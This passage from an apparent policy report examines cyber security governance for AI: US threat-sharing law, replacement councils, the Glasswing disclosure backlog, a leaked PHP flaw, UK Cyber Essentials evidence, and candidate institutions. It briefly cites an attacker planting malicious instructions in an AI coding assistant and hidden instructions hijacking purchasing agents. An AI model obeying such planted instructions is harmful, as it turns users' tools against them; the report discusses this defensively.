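The main US legal protection for sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. (It is often confused with the agency CISA, which has the same initials.) The Act covers exchanges between companies as well as between companies and the government (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Companies that share threat information get protection from liability and antitrust claims, and an exemption from disclosure rules.

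Congress has let the Act lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). It will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, will support a long renewal only if it adds a provision on free speech. The dispute is about past work on disinformation by the agency CISA and has almost nothing to do with threat sharing.

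It is unclear how much harm the lapses have done. On 1 November, 35 business groups told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. But Bureaucracy Times notes that Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, has not seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension. His view carries some weight because his organisation has lobbied for renewal. The lapses were also short, and many companies presumably expected Congress to restore the protection. A permanent expiry could have a larger effect, particularly on firms that have never shared before and whose lawyers are reluctant to approve it.

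Renewing the Act would not by itself settle how it applies to AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, consulted experts from government, industry and universities for *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). Several named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. Experts also said that companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools because they are unsure about liability, and that the Act's age makes AI-specific threats hard to report. The Act predates generative AI and does not specifically address it. A company could reasonably wonder whether the Act covers a report about an AI agent that deleted files with no attacker involved. Congress could remove the doubt by adding AI incidents to the list of information companies may safely share.

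### The council that closed

For years, US officials and infrastructure companies met through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which CISA describes as a forum for joint work on protecting infrastructure. DHS closed it in March 2025 while disbanding many of its advisory groups. Operators felt blindsided, and many lost access to government threat intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

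Companies tried to fill part of the gap by forming the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. According to CyberMaterial, former CISA official Brian Harrell warned that industry groups without federal involvement lack government intelligence and immunity from antitrust law. Without that immunity, rival companies that meet to agree on a common response can look like a cartel, even if they discuss only security.

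In July 2026, nearly 16 months after the closure, DHS launched a replacement called the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CISA manages it and appoints members from industry, trade associations and state and local government. It allows for four types of council: government councils and industry councils for each sector, cross-sector councils for emerging threats, and regional councils. A cross-sector council would be a natural place to discuss a failure in an AI model that banks and hospitals both use.

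DHS exempted ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires such bodies to meet in public. Companies will speak more freely in private, but a small utility without a seat won't hear what they say unless its ISAC or trade association passes it on. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the initial authorisation lasts two years, which is short for a body that has to win back operators who have already seen one forum end.

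### Glasswing: more reports than anyone can fix

AI now makes it easy to share more software flaws than the recipients can act on. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to its Mythos model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. More than 99% of the flaws that Anthropic had found were still unpatched at that point, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Latta. Many maintainers had had little time to respond, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds.

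The later numbers are more troubling. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that had been sent to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the rest may be minor, and the ledger may lag behind the repairs, but the gap is too large for record-keeping delays to be the likely explanation.

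A model can search code continuously, but a maintainer has to confirm that each reported flaw is real, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and release it. If a project with two full-time maintainers receives 100 reports that take four hours each, they will do nothing else for five weeks. Many widely used open-source projects depend on volunteers, who have far less time. The burden here falls mainly on the maintainers, while the company that found the flaws gets the publicity.

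Developers can take on some of this burden themselves by checking each finding before reporting it, sending the most dangerous ones first and including a tested fix. They could also pay maintainers for their time, which would cost very little compared with training a frontier model. Governments can help by setting common procedures. According to Inside Privacy, CISA and agencies in the US, the UK, the Netherlands and Japan issued guidance in July on coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling maintainers about a flaw privately before publishing it.

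The public catalogues of flaws are under similar strain. Security Boulevard's *Trade Groups Urge Faster Federal Action to Address AI-Driven Cyber Risks* reported that NIST has had to limit its analysis of new entries because it receives so many. An organisation that relies on this analysis to decide which updates to install first may need another source.

### PHP: when word gets out first

The October 2026 emergency in PHP shows why people who find software flaws are careful about whom they tell. PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers found two critical flaws in it with help from OpenAI and Google models, and reported them. PHP released fixes on 21 October, but news of the flaws had already leaked.

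Many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before systems were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. It is hard to know whether the quick response prevented a disaster or whether attackers would have struggled anyway.

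Telling more people in advance helps them prepare, but makes a leak more likely. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of letting it slip, a group of ten will keep it about 90% of the time, and a group of 100 only about 37%. For a flaw that affects most of the web, 100 people would barely cover the largest hosting companies.

One compromise is to announce the date and hour of an urgent update without describing the flaw. Site owners could then have staff ready, which would especially help organisations that normally take weeks to install updates. But this reveals more than it used to, because an attacker who learns that PHP has a critical flaw can use a model to search for it. The warning should therefore come only hours before the fix. Organisations also need a temporary protection they can apply without knowing the details, as the BBC and Wikimedia did.

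### Two letters

Ten US trade associations set out what they wanted from the government on 14 May 2026, in American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). They represent chemical distributors, community banks, health companies and software firms, among others. Several of their twelve requests concern sharing:

- Restore and modernise the CIPAC framework for meetings between government and industry.
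- Renew the 2015 Act.
- Invest in the public catalogue of software flaws so that it can handle the extra volume.
- Simplify overlapping rules on reporting cyber incidents.
- Encourage AI developers, agencies and infrastructure operators to test advanced models together.

They also asked for a national risk assessment, a workforce plan, and help adopting AI agents securely, building on existing guidance. The government has since met some of the requests. ANCHOR-CI replaced CIPAC seven weeks later, but the 2015 Act has had only a short extension. The request about incident rules is partly self-interested, since businesses usually prefer fewer obligations, but it is still reasonable to ask that a company under attack fill in one form instead of four.

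On 27 August more than 100 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Visa and Mastercard, signed a second letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. They asked every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as an incident, and security companies to share threat intelligence and tested playbooks. They also asked governments to fund defences for essential services that lack staff or money, and to widen "trusted access programs", which give vetted defenders the use of powerful models. They wanted frontier AI companies to provide access, significant funding, training and hands-on support.

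IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) noted that the letter's signatories had promised no money. Wolfgang Goerlich, one of the security advisers it quoted, counted 116 organisations among them and said, "Not one hospital or water utility signed." Another adviser, Summer Craze Fowler, argued that access to the models would not help operators without staff who know how to use them. She asked who at a local water company would build the controls the models need, and proposed subsidised tools and a corps of trained defenders.

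The criticism is slightly unfair as a description of the text, which does call for funding and practical help, but it does apply to the signatories, who could have said how much they would give. Mengesha uses the term "cheap talk" for commitments that are easy to announce and unlikely to be honoured. The public could have checked a developer's promise of 200 engineers for a year, or of free service for every water utility below a certain size.

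In May, 35 members of the US House also asked the national cyber director to "expand controlled defensive access" to powerful models through a voluntary framework, according to MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats* (2026). Giving every defender early access would raise the risk of misuse, so developers should probably start with the maintainers of widely used software. One fix from them protects everyone who installs it, whereas a water company that finds a mistake in its own settings can make only its own systems safer.

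Small operators would usually do better to get access through a body that already helps them. The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit organisation, announced a pilot of this kind with OpenAI in September. According to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), state and local governments will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide which to deal with first. Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security staff, so help with setting priorities could be worth more to them than help with finding more weaknesses. After Glasswing, the pilot's organisers would do well to count the weaknesses that participants fix as well as those they find.

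## Does guidance change what organisations do, and should it be compulsory?

Security guidance can fail because an organisation never hears of it, hears of it but does nothing, or follows it and is harmed anyway. The evidence is strongest on the first of these and weakest on the last, which is close to untested for AI agents. The joint guidance on agents appeared in May 2026 and the NCSC's interim advice in August, so nobody has had time to compare several years of incidents at organisations that did and didn't follow the advice. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary cyber security, where the UK has run a certification scheme since 2014 and surveyed businesses for almost as long.

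### Knowing and following

In late 2025, Ipsos named several government schemes and campaigns to UK businesses, and 58% recognised at least one, according to DSIT. That was up from 38% a year earlier, but the list had gained two new items, which may explain part of the rise. Recognition is also a weak test of knowledge. More businesses said they had heard of the Software Security Code of Practice (22%), which came out in May 2025 and mainly concerns software vendors, than of Cyber Essentials (17%), which is more than ten years old. Some respondents probably said yes because the name sounded plausible.

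Of the businesses that recognised something, 38% said they had made at least one change as a result, and 46% had done nothing. So roughly 22 businesses in every 100 had both noticed official advice and acted on it. They had mostly done practical things such as updating a firewall, training staff or hiring an outside provider. (Some of those that did nothing may already have had the right protections.)

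For AI, the only evidence so far is what businesses say they intend to do. Among businesses using or considering AI, 24% already had security practices for it, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. If Ipsos repeats the question, the next survey will show how many of the 38% followed through.

### Why advice misses small firms

Many more small firms use AI than know the official security advice. In Australia, 43% of small and medium businesses reported some AI use between December 2025 and February 2026, according to a government survey discussed in *AI adoption insights* (Leaver, 2026). A separate National Australia Bank survey put the figure at 42%, as reported in *AI uptake surges among SMEs* (Barnes, 2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found 61% across 12 countries, but Inc. Arabia notes that it recruited firms through online platforms,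 so the sample leans towards firms comfortable with technology.

By contrast, 13% of the UK's micro and small businesses had heard of the NCSC's Small Business Guide, which the agency wrote for them. Comparing Australian AI use with British awareness is rough, but the gap also exists within the UK, where 21% of businesses had adopted AI tools.

DSIT's interviews suggest why. Small businesses often felt that official guidance was written for bigger systems than theirs, and one owner wanted "a really simple" guide to what to think about. Another had asked their grandchildren, who went "too deep". About 44% of micro businesses and 64% of small ones have an outside cyber security provider, and one chief executive said that the IT provider "has the final say".

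A government that wants to reach small firms might therefore do better to write guidance for their IT providers, who each look after many customers. It could also concentrate on vendors. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports that most firms in the OECD survey use off-the-shelf AI products, so a safe default setting protects them whether or not they have read any guidance.

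### Cyber Essentials: five controls and a certificate

The best-studied case of guidance with a certificate attached is the UK's Cyber Essentials. Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, explains that a forerunner of the NCSC had investigated attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable, but their techniques were ordinary, and one or more of five controls would have stopped them:

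- **Firewalls** block connections from the internet that the organisation doesn't need.
- **Secure configuration** means setting up computers to do only what their job requires.
- **User access control** limits each account to the programs and data its owner needs, which is least privilege again.
- **Malware protection** keeps known malicious software and untrusted programs from running.
- **Security update management** means installing fixes for known flaws, within 14 days for serious ones.

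For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. Both certificates last a year.

Organisations received 61,430 certificates in the year to 30 June 2026, including 15,185 for Plus, according to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). This is strong growth for a scheme that had certified about 31,000 organisations by early 2024. But The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* noted that the 2024 figure was under 1% of more than 5 million eligible organisations, and the share is still below 1%.

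That percentage is a little unfair, because most of the 5 million are people working alone. DSIT's survey leaves out sole traders and represents about 1.4 million businesses. The 46,245 basic certificates equal about 3% of that number at most. But 5% of businesses in the survey said they held one, so some respondents were probably mistaken about their certificate.

Size makes an enormous difference:

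| Size of business | Had heard of Cyber Essentials, late 2025 | Held a certificate, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Micro (under 10 staff) | 14% | 0.2% |
| Small (10–49) | 25% | 3.8% |
| Medium (50–249) | 56% | 12.6% |
| Large (250 or more) | 64% | 30.8% |

The certificate figures come from the scheme's operator. They are older than the awareness figures, and they count sole traders as micro businesses, which makes the 0.2% lower than it would otherwise be. Neither point changes the pattern much.

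### Does the certificate make anyone safer?

The government's main evidence is Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, and interviewed 33 of the first group. Among holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 85% said they understood the risks better. One large employer said the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 or 600 computers near the end of their lives, which nobody would otherwise have been watching.

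The consultants did not try to measure whether certified organisations suffered fewer successful attacks, because they thought attacks might be infrequent and victims might not want to disclose them. This is understandable, but it means the evaluation rests mostly on opinion. Organisations without certificates were about as confident in their own security as those with them, so confidence is a poor guide to how secure an organisation is.

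Certificate holders also rated how fully they would have put each of the five controls in place without certification, and the average scores ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If they were right, the certificate changed little. Pye Tait Consulting suspected that some holders overstated what they would have done, and the case of the employer with the ageing computers suggests the same.

The government has claimed more than the evaluation supports. In a speech on the UK government's website, Feryal Clark, the cyber security minister at the time, said that organisations requiring the certificate from their suppliers were known to have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the evaluation's survey, published the same day, 8% of certificate holders had noticed such a reduction and 57% said it was too difficult to gauge. The minister may have had other evidence.

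### The 92% figure

Anne W reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. She attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that eligible organisations get with the certificate, but gives no sample size or method. An earlier figure, based on 2022 claims, was that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy.

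Insurance claims are better evidence than firms' confidence, because a claim follows an actual loss. But firms that seek certification differ from other firms in ways that also affect claims. In the evaluation, certificate holders rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for other firms, and worried firms probably take more care even without certification. Many holders had government contracts, so a customer was already checking on them. Firms with a competent IT manager also find the certificate easier to get.

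A worked example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 1% of careful firms and 5% of careless ones make a claim each year, and that the certificate has no effect. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of the others are, then 1.4% of certified firms will make a claim, compared with 3.8% of the others. Certified firms would look 63% safer only because more of them were careful to begin with.

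It is harder to explain a figure as high as 92% this way. Even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, the careless ones would have to be at least 12.5 times as likely to claim. So the controls probably help, but their true effect is likely to be smaller than the minister's figure. The figure may also be distorted because the free policy covers only £25,000, and a certified firm with a bigger policy elsewhere might claim on that one instead.

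Comparing firms can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making security controls appear to cause breaches. Large businesses have far more controls than micro businesses and report more breaches (69% against 42%), but they are also bigger targets and notice more of the breaches they suffer. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, now in its fifth year, improves on a single snapshot by studying how organisations' security measures relate to their incidents over time.

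### What the academic studies add

Pye Tait Consulting summarised two technical studies that tested the controls themselves. In 2015, Such and colleagues found that the five controls dealt with 99% of 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet. In 2019, they looked at 20 small and medium firms, where the controls fully dealt with 69% of 137 flaws and partly dealt with another 29%. The drop from 99% to 69% is a reason for caution in applying results from a list of flaws to working offices. Both studies also assume that somebody applies the controls properly, which is hard to achieve through guidance.

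One of the better studies of compulsory rules, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), examines American state laws that make companies tell people when their data has leaked. The states passed these laws at different times, so the study compares states that had a law with states that did not have one yet. The laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. That benefit is modest, but the method avoids much of the problem with the insurance comparison, because individual firms did not choose whether to be covered.

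Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, found that American health organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures later, but that the benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. This gives some support to sceptics of compulsion. A hospital that buys a system because it must may put less thought into using it. However, investment made under pressure still brought some benefit, and some hospitals would otherwise have bought nothing.

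### Purchasing, contracts, insurance and liability

Governments can give guidance force without passing a law, by requiring their suppliers to follow it. Since 2014 the UK government has required Cyber Essentials certification for certain central government contracts, including some that involve personal information. In the evaluation, 35% of holders named this as their main reason for first getting certified, the most common answer. Holders also said a third of the contracts they had signed in the past year required the certificate.

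Large companies have begun to copy this. DSIT found that 26% of large businesses required Cyber Essentials from their suppliers in late 2025, up from 10% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of small businesses that said they held the certificate rose from 5% to 12%. The supplier requirements probably contributed to that rise, although the survey can't prove it. More than 140 firms have since signed a government pledge that includes requiring the certificate across their supply chains.

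A buyer loses its leverage when it needs the product more than the vendor needs the sale. An interviewee at a medium-sized wholesaler or retailer told DSIT's interviewers that the firm's new customer database didn't support multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The interviewee had pointed this out during the installation, but the firm went ahead anyway. A small firm that wants a particular AI assistant is likely to accept a similar security gap.

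Insurers can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. One charity told interviewers that without Cyber Essentials, insurance would be "prohibitively expensive". But only 10% of UK businesses have a specific cyber policy. Another 37% have some cover within a wider policy, and 22% didn't know whether they were insured, even though Ipsos spoke to the person most responsible for security. Insurers also price risks from past claims, and they have few claims involving AI agents. An organisation should check whether its policy pays only for break-ins or also covers an agent's mistakes, such as ordering 10,000 chairs in error.

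Liability works more slowly, since somebody has to be harmed first. An adopting organisation can't count on avoiding liability by blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement discounts. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him.

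Recovering the money from the vendor is harder. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treat software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim without proving the manufacturer was negligent. But these rules compensate individuals, so a company that loses money to a hijacked purchasing agent must normally rely on its contract. Standard software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at roughly what the customer has paid, which could be far less than one fraudulent invoice.

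### What the law already requires

The five most important laws or proposed laws in the countries discussed here mostly cover essential services and vendors, not ordinary offices.

| Law | Who it covers | Main security duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of AI systems, and organisations that use "high-risk" ones | Providers must make high-risk systems secure; users must monitor them, assign competent human oversight and keep logs for at least six months | In force since August 2024; high-risk duties originally due in August 2026, with a delay proposed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
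| EU NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, such as energy, health and transport | Manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers; give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours | National laws due by October 2024; many countries were late |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents; later, design products securely and supply updates | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
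| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Operators of critical infrastructure | Run a risk management programme; report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and others within 72 | Risk programme rules began in February 2023 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, large data centres, IT service providers and critical suppliers | Manage cyber risks; give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours | Still before Parliament in October 2026 |

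The strictest rules in the AI Act probably wouldn't apply to a company using an AI agent to buy office supplies. They cover high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of essential services. If the same company used AI to screen job applicants, it would have to assign somebody competent to oversee the system and keep its logs. The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were late, so a company would need to confirm the current start date before planning around it.

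NIS2 applies whether or not a system uses AI. A hospital with an AI purchasing agent must secure it as part of its network, and the hospital's senior managers must approve the security measures and can be held liable for failures. A furniture shop with the same agent has no such duty under NIS2.

The Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on the vendor instead. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, describes the tighter reporting rules that began in September, and Marrs (2026), in *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Starts Today*, asks whether businesses can report an attack within 24 hours. The first report need only be an early warning, with more detail due within 72 hours, so the deadline is easier to meet than it sounds. The Act has a bigger gap in that it generally doesn't cover services that run entirely online, which is how many organisations use AI, although NIS2 covers some of those providers.

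Australian operators can satisfy the cyber part of their risk programme by following one of several existing frameworks, including the Essential Eight, ISO 27001 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. This is a sensible way to turn guidance into law, because Parliament doesn't have to write the technical detail. However, whatever the frameworks leave out about AI agents is also missing from the law.

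The UK bill could do the most for small organisations, although few of them would have duties under it. It would regulate medium and large companies that manage other firms' IT, and many small businesses already rely on these companies for security. The bill had completed its committee stage in the House of Lords by mid-September, but ministers were still adding to it. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, reported a possible ban on essential services buying from risky vendors. The UK could then order private operators to do what Australia only asked of its own in the case of DeepSeek. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, an amendment of 19 October would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow after consultation.

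### The case for compulsion

The main argument for compulsion is that poor security often harms others rather than the organisation that skimped on it. In DSIT's figures, the typical business that had a breach put the cost of its most disruptive one at £0. Three-quarters put it at £200 or less, and only the worst 5% put it at £4,000 or more. A firm could reasonably conclude from this that even a cheap certificate is poor value. But it would be leaving out the harm to the customer whose bank details were in the stolen file, and to the larger company that the attacker reached through the firm's email account.

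The harm to others can be much larger with AI. A vendor that saves money on security puts every customer at risk, and few customers can inspect the product well enough to respond by switching vendors. Advice alone also does not stop firms from free riding on other firms' reports of attacks and on the research others pay for to find flaws.

The survey evidence supports the same conclusion. Nearly half of the businesses that recognised official advice did not act on it, whereas contract requirements have led organisations to get certified. This doesn't show that certification made them safer, but organisations can't benefit from controls they never adopt.

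### The case against

The usual objection to compulsion, that it produces box-ticking, is partly true. One charity told DSIT's interviewers that it was considering Cyber Essentials Plus "more as a means to an end" than because it was useful. Pye Tait Consulting also found that, of 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. ISO 27001 mainly certifies how an organisation manages security, so a company can have impressive policies and still be slow to install updates. Box-ticking does much less harm when the box records the result of a test, such as whether the finance system refused an AI agent's attempt to approve a payment.

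Rules also go out of date. Cyber Essentials has kept the same five controls since 2014, and its operators review the details every year, so the basic design has lasted well. But its 14-day deadline for installing urgent fixes now looks slow. It seemed demanding a few years ago, and the NCSC now wants organisations to install them within hours. A law that fixed the deadline at 14 days would have given slow companies a defence, so the deadline belongs in a document that a regulator can change.

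The most serious objection to compulsion is the burden on small firms. If a certificate costs £300, certifying 1.4 million businesses would cost about £420 million a year, excluding the cost of fixing any problems. Much of that money would probably be wasted, because only 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, and the typical victim said that even the most disruptive one cost nothing. Some firms couldn't comply at a reasonable cost. One large manufacturer said that its machines ran on old software that would fail Cyber Essentials. Companies that trade across borders also face several regimes at once. *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026) describes this problem for the UK and the EU. Flack is a partner in a security firm and may benefit if compliance looks difficult, but the regimes do overlap.

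These objections are strong against making every organisation follow all guidance, which hardly anyone proposes, but much weaker against a few testable duties for vendors of widely used AI products, IT service providers and essential services. Those organisations can do the most damage to others and can usually afford to comply. Compulsory guidance would achieve little for a dental practice or a furniture shop that a safer product and a competent IT provider couldn't.

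Even for large organisations, there is little evidence that compulsion reduces harm, so governments should try to gather more as they introduce new duties. If a government applied a new duty to one sector a year before another, and collected the same incident reports from both, researchers could compare the sectors much as Romanosky and colleagues compared American states. Researchers would find it much harder to tell whether a law worked if it applied to everyone at once.

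## Which institutions could provide the guidance and the coordination?

Even a short list of compulsory duties needs someone to write it, someone to test products against it and someone with the power to punish firms that ignore it. No existing body does all of this well. It is easier to see who could help after splitting the work into five jobs:

- **Writing baseline advice** on matters such as permissions and logs, in language a small firm's IT provider can use.
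- **Setting technical standards** precise enough for an assessor to check.
- **Testing models and products**, for example to learn how easily a hidden instruction can hijack a purchasing agent.
- **Passing on warnings** about attacks, accidents and software flaws.
- **Making organisations act**, through law, supervision, contracts or insurance.

Testing, enforcing rules and passing on warnings require different strengths. A tester needs technical knowledge and access to models, preferably before release. It also needs independence, because a good result is worth a lot of money to the developer. An enforcer mainly needs authority and can hire experts. An institution that passes on warnings must act quickly and reach organisations too small to send anyone to meetings. All three need stable funding, because staff turnover does damage; a warning network, for example, loses the contacts that make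 it useful when its staff keep leaving.

Some of these strengths are hard to combine in one institution. A hospital will more readily admit a mistake to an adviser than to an inspector who can fine it, so the body that collects warnings should probably not issue fines.

### The candidates

| Candidate | A recent output | Strengths | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber agencies | The joint guidance on agents, May 2026 | Knowledge of attacks; independence from vendors | Little power over most private firms |
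| Standards bodies | ETSI's European Standard for AI security, January 2026 | Precision; acceptance in many countries | Slow |
| Government AI institutes | The UK institute's hacking tests of new models | Technical knowledge; early access to models | No power over adopting organisations |
| Sector regulators | The FCA's review of frontier AI, September 2026 | Authority; regular contact with firms | Their powers stop at the edge of the sector |
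| Industry groups | OWASP's list of risks for agents | Speed; practical experience | Nobody has to follow them |
| AI developers | OpenAI's plan to subsidise defenders' access to its models | The best knowledge of the models | They profit from adoption |
| Insurers and auditors | ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | Influence over firms that no regulator visits | Few past AI claims; auditors depend on fees from the firms they audit |

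Formal standards bodies work best on problems that practitioners have mostly solved. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's agency for communications technology, contrasts this "trailing-edge" work with trying to codify every new risk. At the time, no formal standard covered how agents communicate with one another or connect securely to tools. Companies and volunteers had written the early specifications, including the Model Context Protocol. This suggests a sensible order, in which an industry group drafts a specification, organisations try it out, and a body such as ISO turns it into a standard once people know which parts matter.

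Among the industry groups, the Coalition for Secure AI, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published design principles for secure agents in 2025. OWASP depends on volunteers, who can describe a new attack within months but have no obligation to keep their lists up to date. The Frontier Model Forum, which published its brief on agent security this year, has the closest contact with developers because they are its members, but this also makes it badly placed to judge them.

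### CISA's wide mandate and smaller staff

CISA has the broadest formal role of any US agency in protecting essential services. It is the national coordinator for this work and oversees partnerships with industry in 16 sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. However, its binding directives apply only to federal agencies, so a private bank could learn from them but is free to ignore them. In June 2026 CISA told federal agencies to fix software flaws in order of risk instead of patching everything as fast as possible, according to PYMNTS's *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push* (2026). As an example, acting director Nick Andersen said that keeping a major bank's bulk payment system running matters far more than protecting one local branch.

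CISA has lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since President Trump returned to office. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reported in August that several Democratic members of Congress had asked GAO to examine the effects. Some are already visible. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), CISA did not replace its chief AI officer after she left last year and did not get initial access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did. An industry source said companies were finding it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. That may be the most serious loss, because CISA can't give orders to companies and so depends on them knowing and trusting its staff.

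The government's plans for CISA conflict. In September, Cybersecurity Dive reported that about 250 people had tentative job offers and that the homeland security secretary wanted about 600 new staff. The Record reported that he had told Congress that hiring on this scale should wait for a permanent director. But the administration's budget proposal would cut nearly 900 more posts, according to HSToday's *DHS Plans to Rebuild CISA Workforce After Director Confirmation*, or as many as 766, according to Axios. If both plans went ahead, CISA would be smaller than it is now.

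Route Fifty's *Lawmaker proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* (2026) calls the security plans for all 16 critical infrastructure sectors "long-outdated", and a Senate bill would give CISA a year to update them. GAO wants the Department of Homeland Security to improve its instructions to sector agencies on assessing AI risks. As of July, the department expected to finish by 31 March 2027 because it was waiting for a wider review of federal policy.

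CISA is still the natural US body to write baseline advice and pass on warnings. It should soon receive more information, since it is finalising a rule that will require infrastructure operators to report cyberattacks and ransom payments. But it can't compel most private firms to act, and it can't test the most capable models without access to them. Even before the cuts, some experts doubted that it protected infrastructure effectively, so restoring the lost posts would not be enough.

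### Should AI become a critical infrastructure sector?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US non-profit, wants the president to make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, the group wants CISA to lead because the agency already manages eight sectors and can coordinate across departments. Companies in a designated sector can get security software, threat intelligence and help during incidents, often free of charge.

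The argument for a separate sector is that many organisations depend on a few suppliers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* gives the example of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official product, which had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. No customer could have prevented this, so there is a good case for supervising the supplier.

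However, the proposal is mainly about protecting AI suppliers. It defines the sector as the organisations that develop, train and run AI systems, along with their data centres and specialised chips. A water company that uses an AI assistant would stay in the water sector and benefit only indirectly, for instance if the lead agency set security standards for the assistant's developer.

The government also set a discouraging precedent in 2024, when it declined to create a space sector. Officials explained that space systems were already part of "many different sectors". Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space had existing regulators, whereas no comparable authority covers AI. The distinction is fair, but the officials' reason applies at least as well to AI, which banks, hospitals and power companies all use.

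Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that choosing a lead agency would set off a turf war. The Commerce and Treasury departments have both had larger roles in AI policy under Trump. Another former official, Bob Kolasky, thinks companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually be designated as critical infrastructure, but he said the 16 existing sectors vary greatly in how they work.

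GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that CISA is starting to focus less on sectors and more on the particular systems whose failure would do the most harm. Andersen complained that the IT sector's council had become the "everything council" because officials encouraged everyone from data centre operators to undersea cable companies to join.

ANCHOR-CI, the new framework for meetings between government and industry, offers an easier option. According to Hayden, it lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could add the main AI developers to the IT sector and form a small council of developers, vendors and the organisations that depend on them. This would provide much of the coordination without a long argument over who is responsible for AI. The government would still need Congress to make security standards enforceable.

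### The US testing institute

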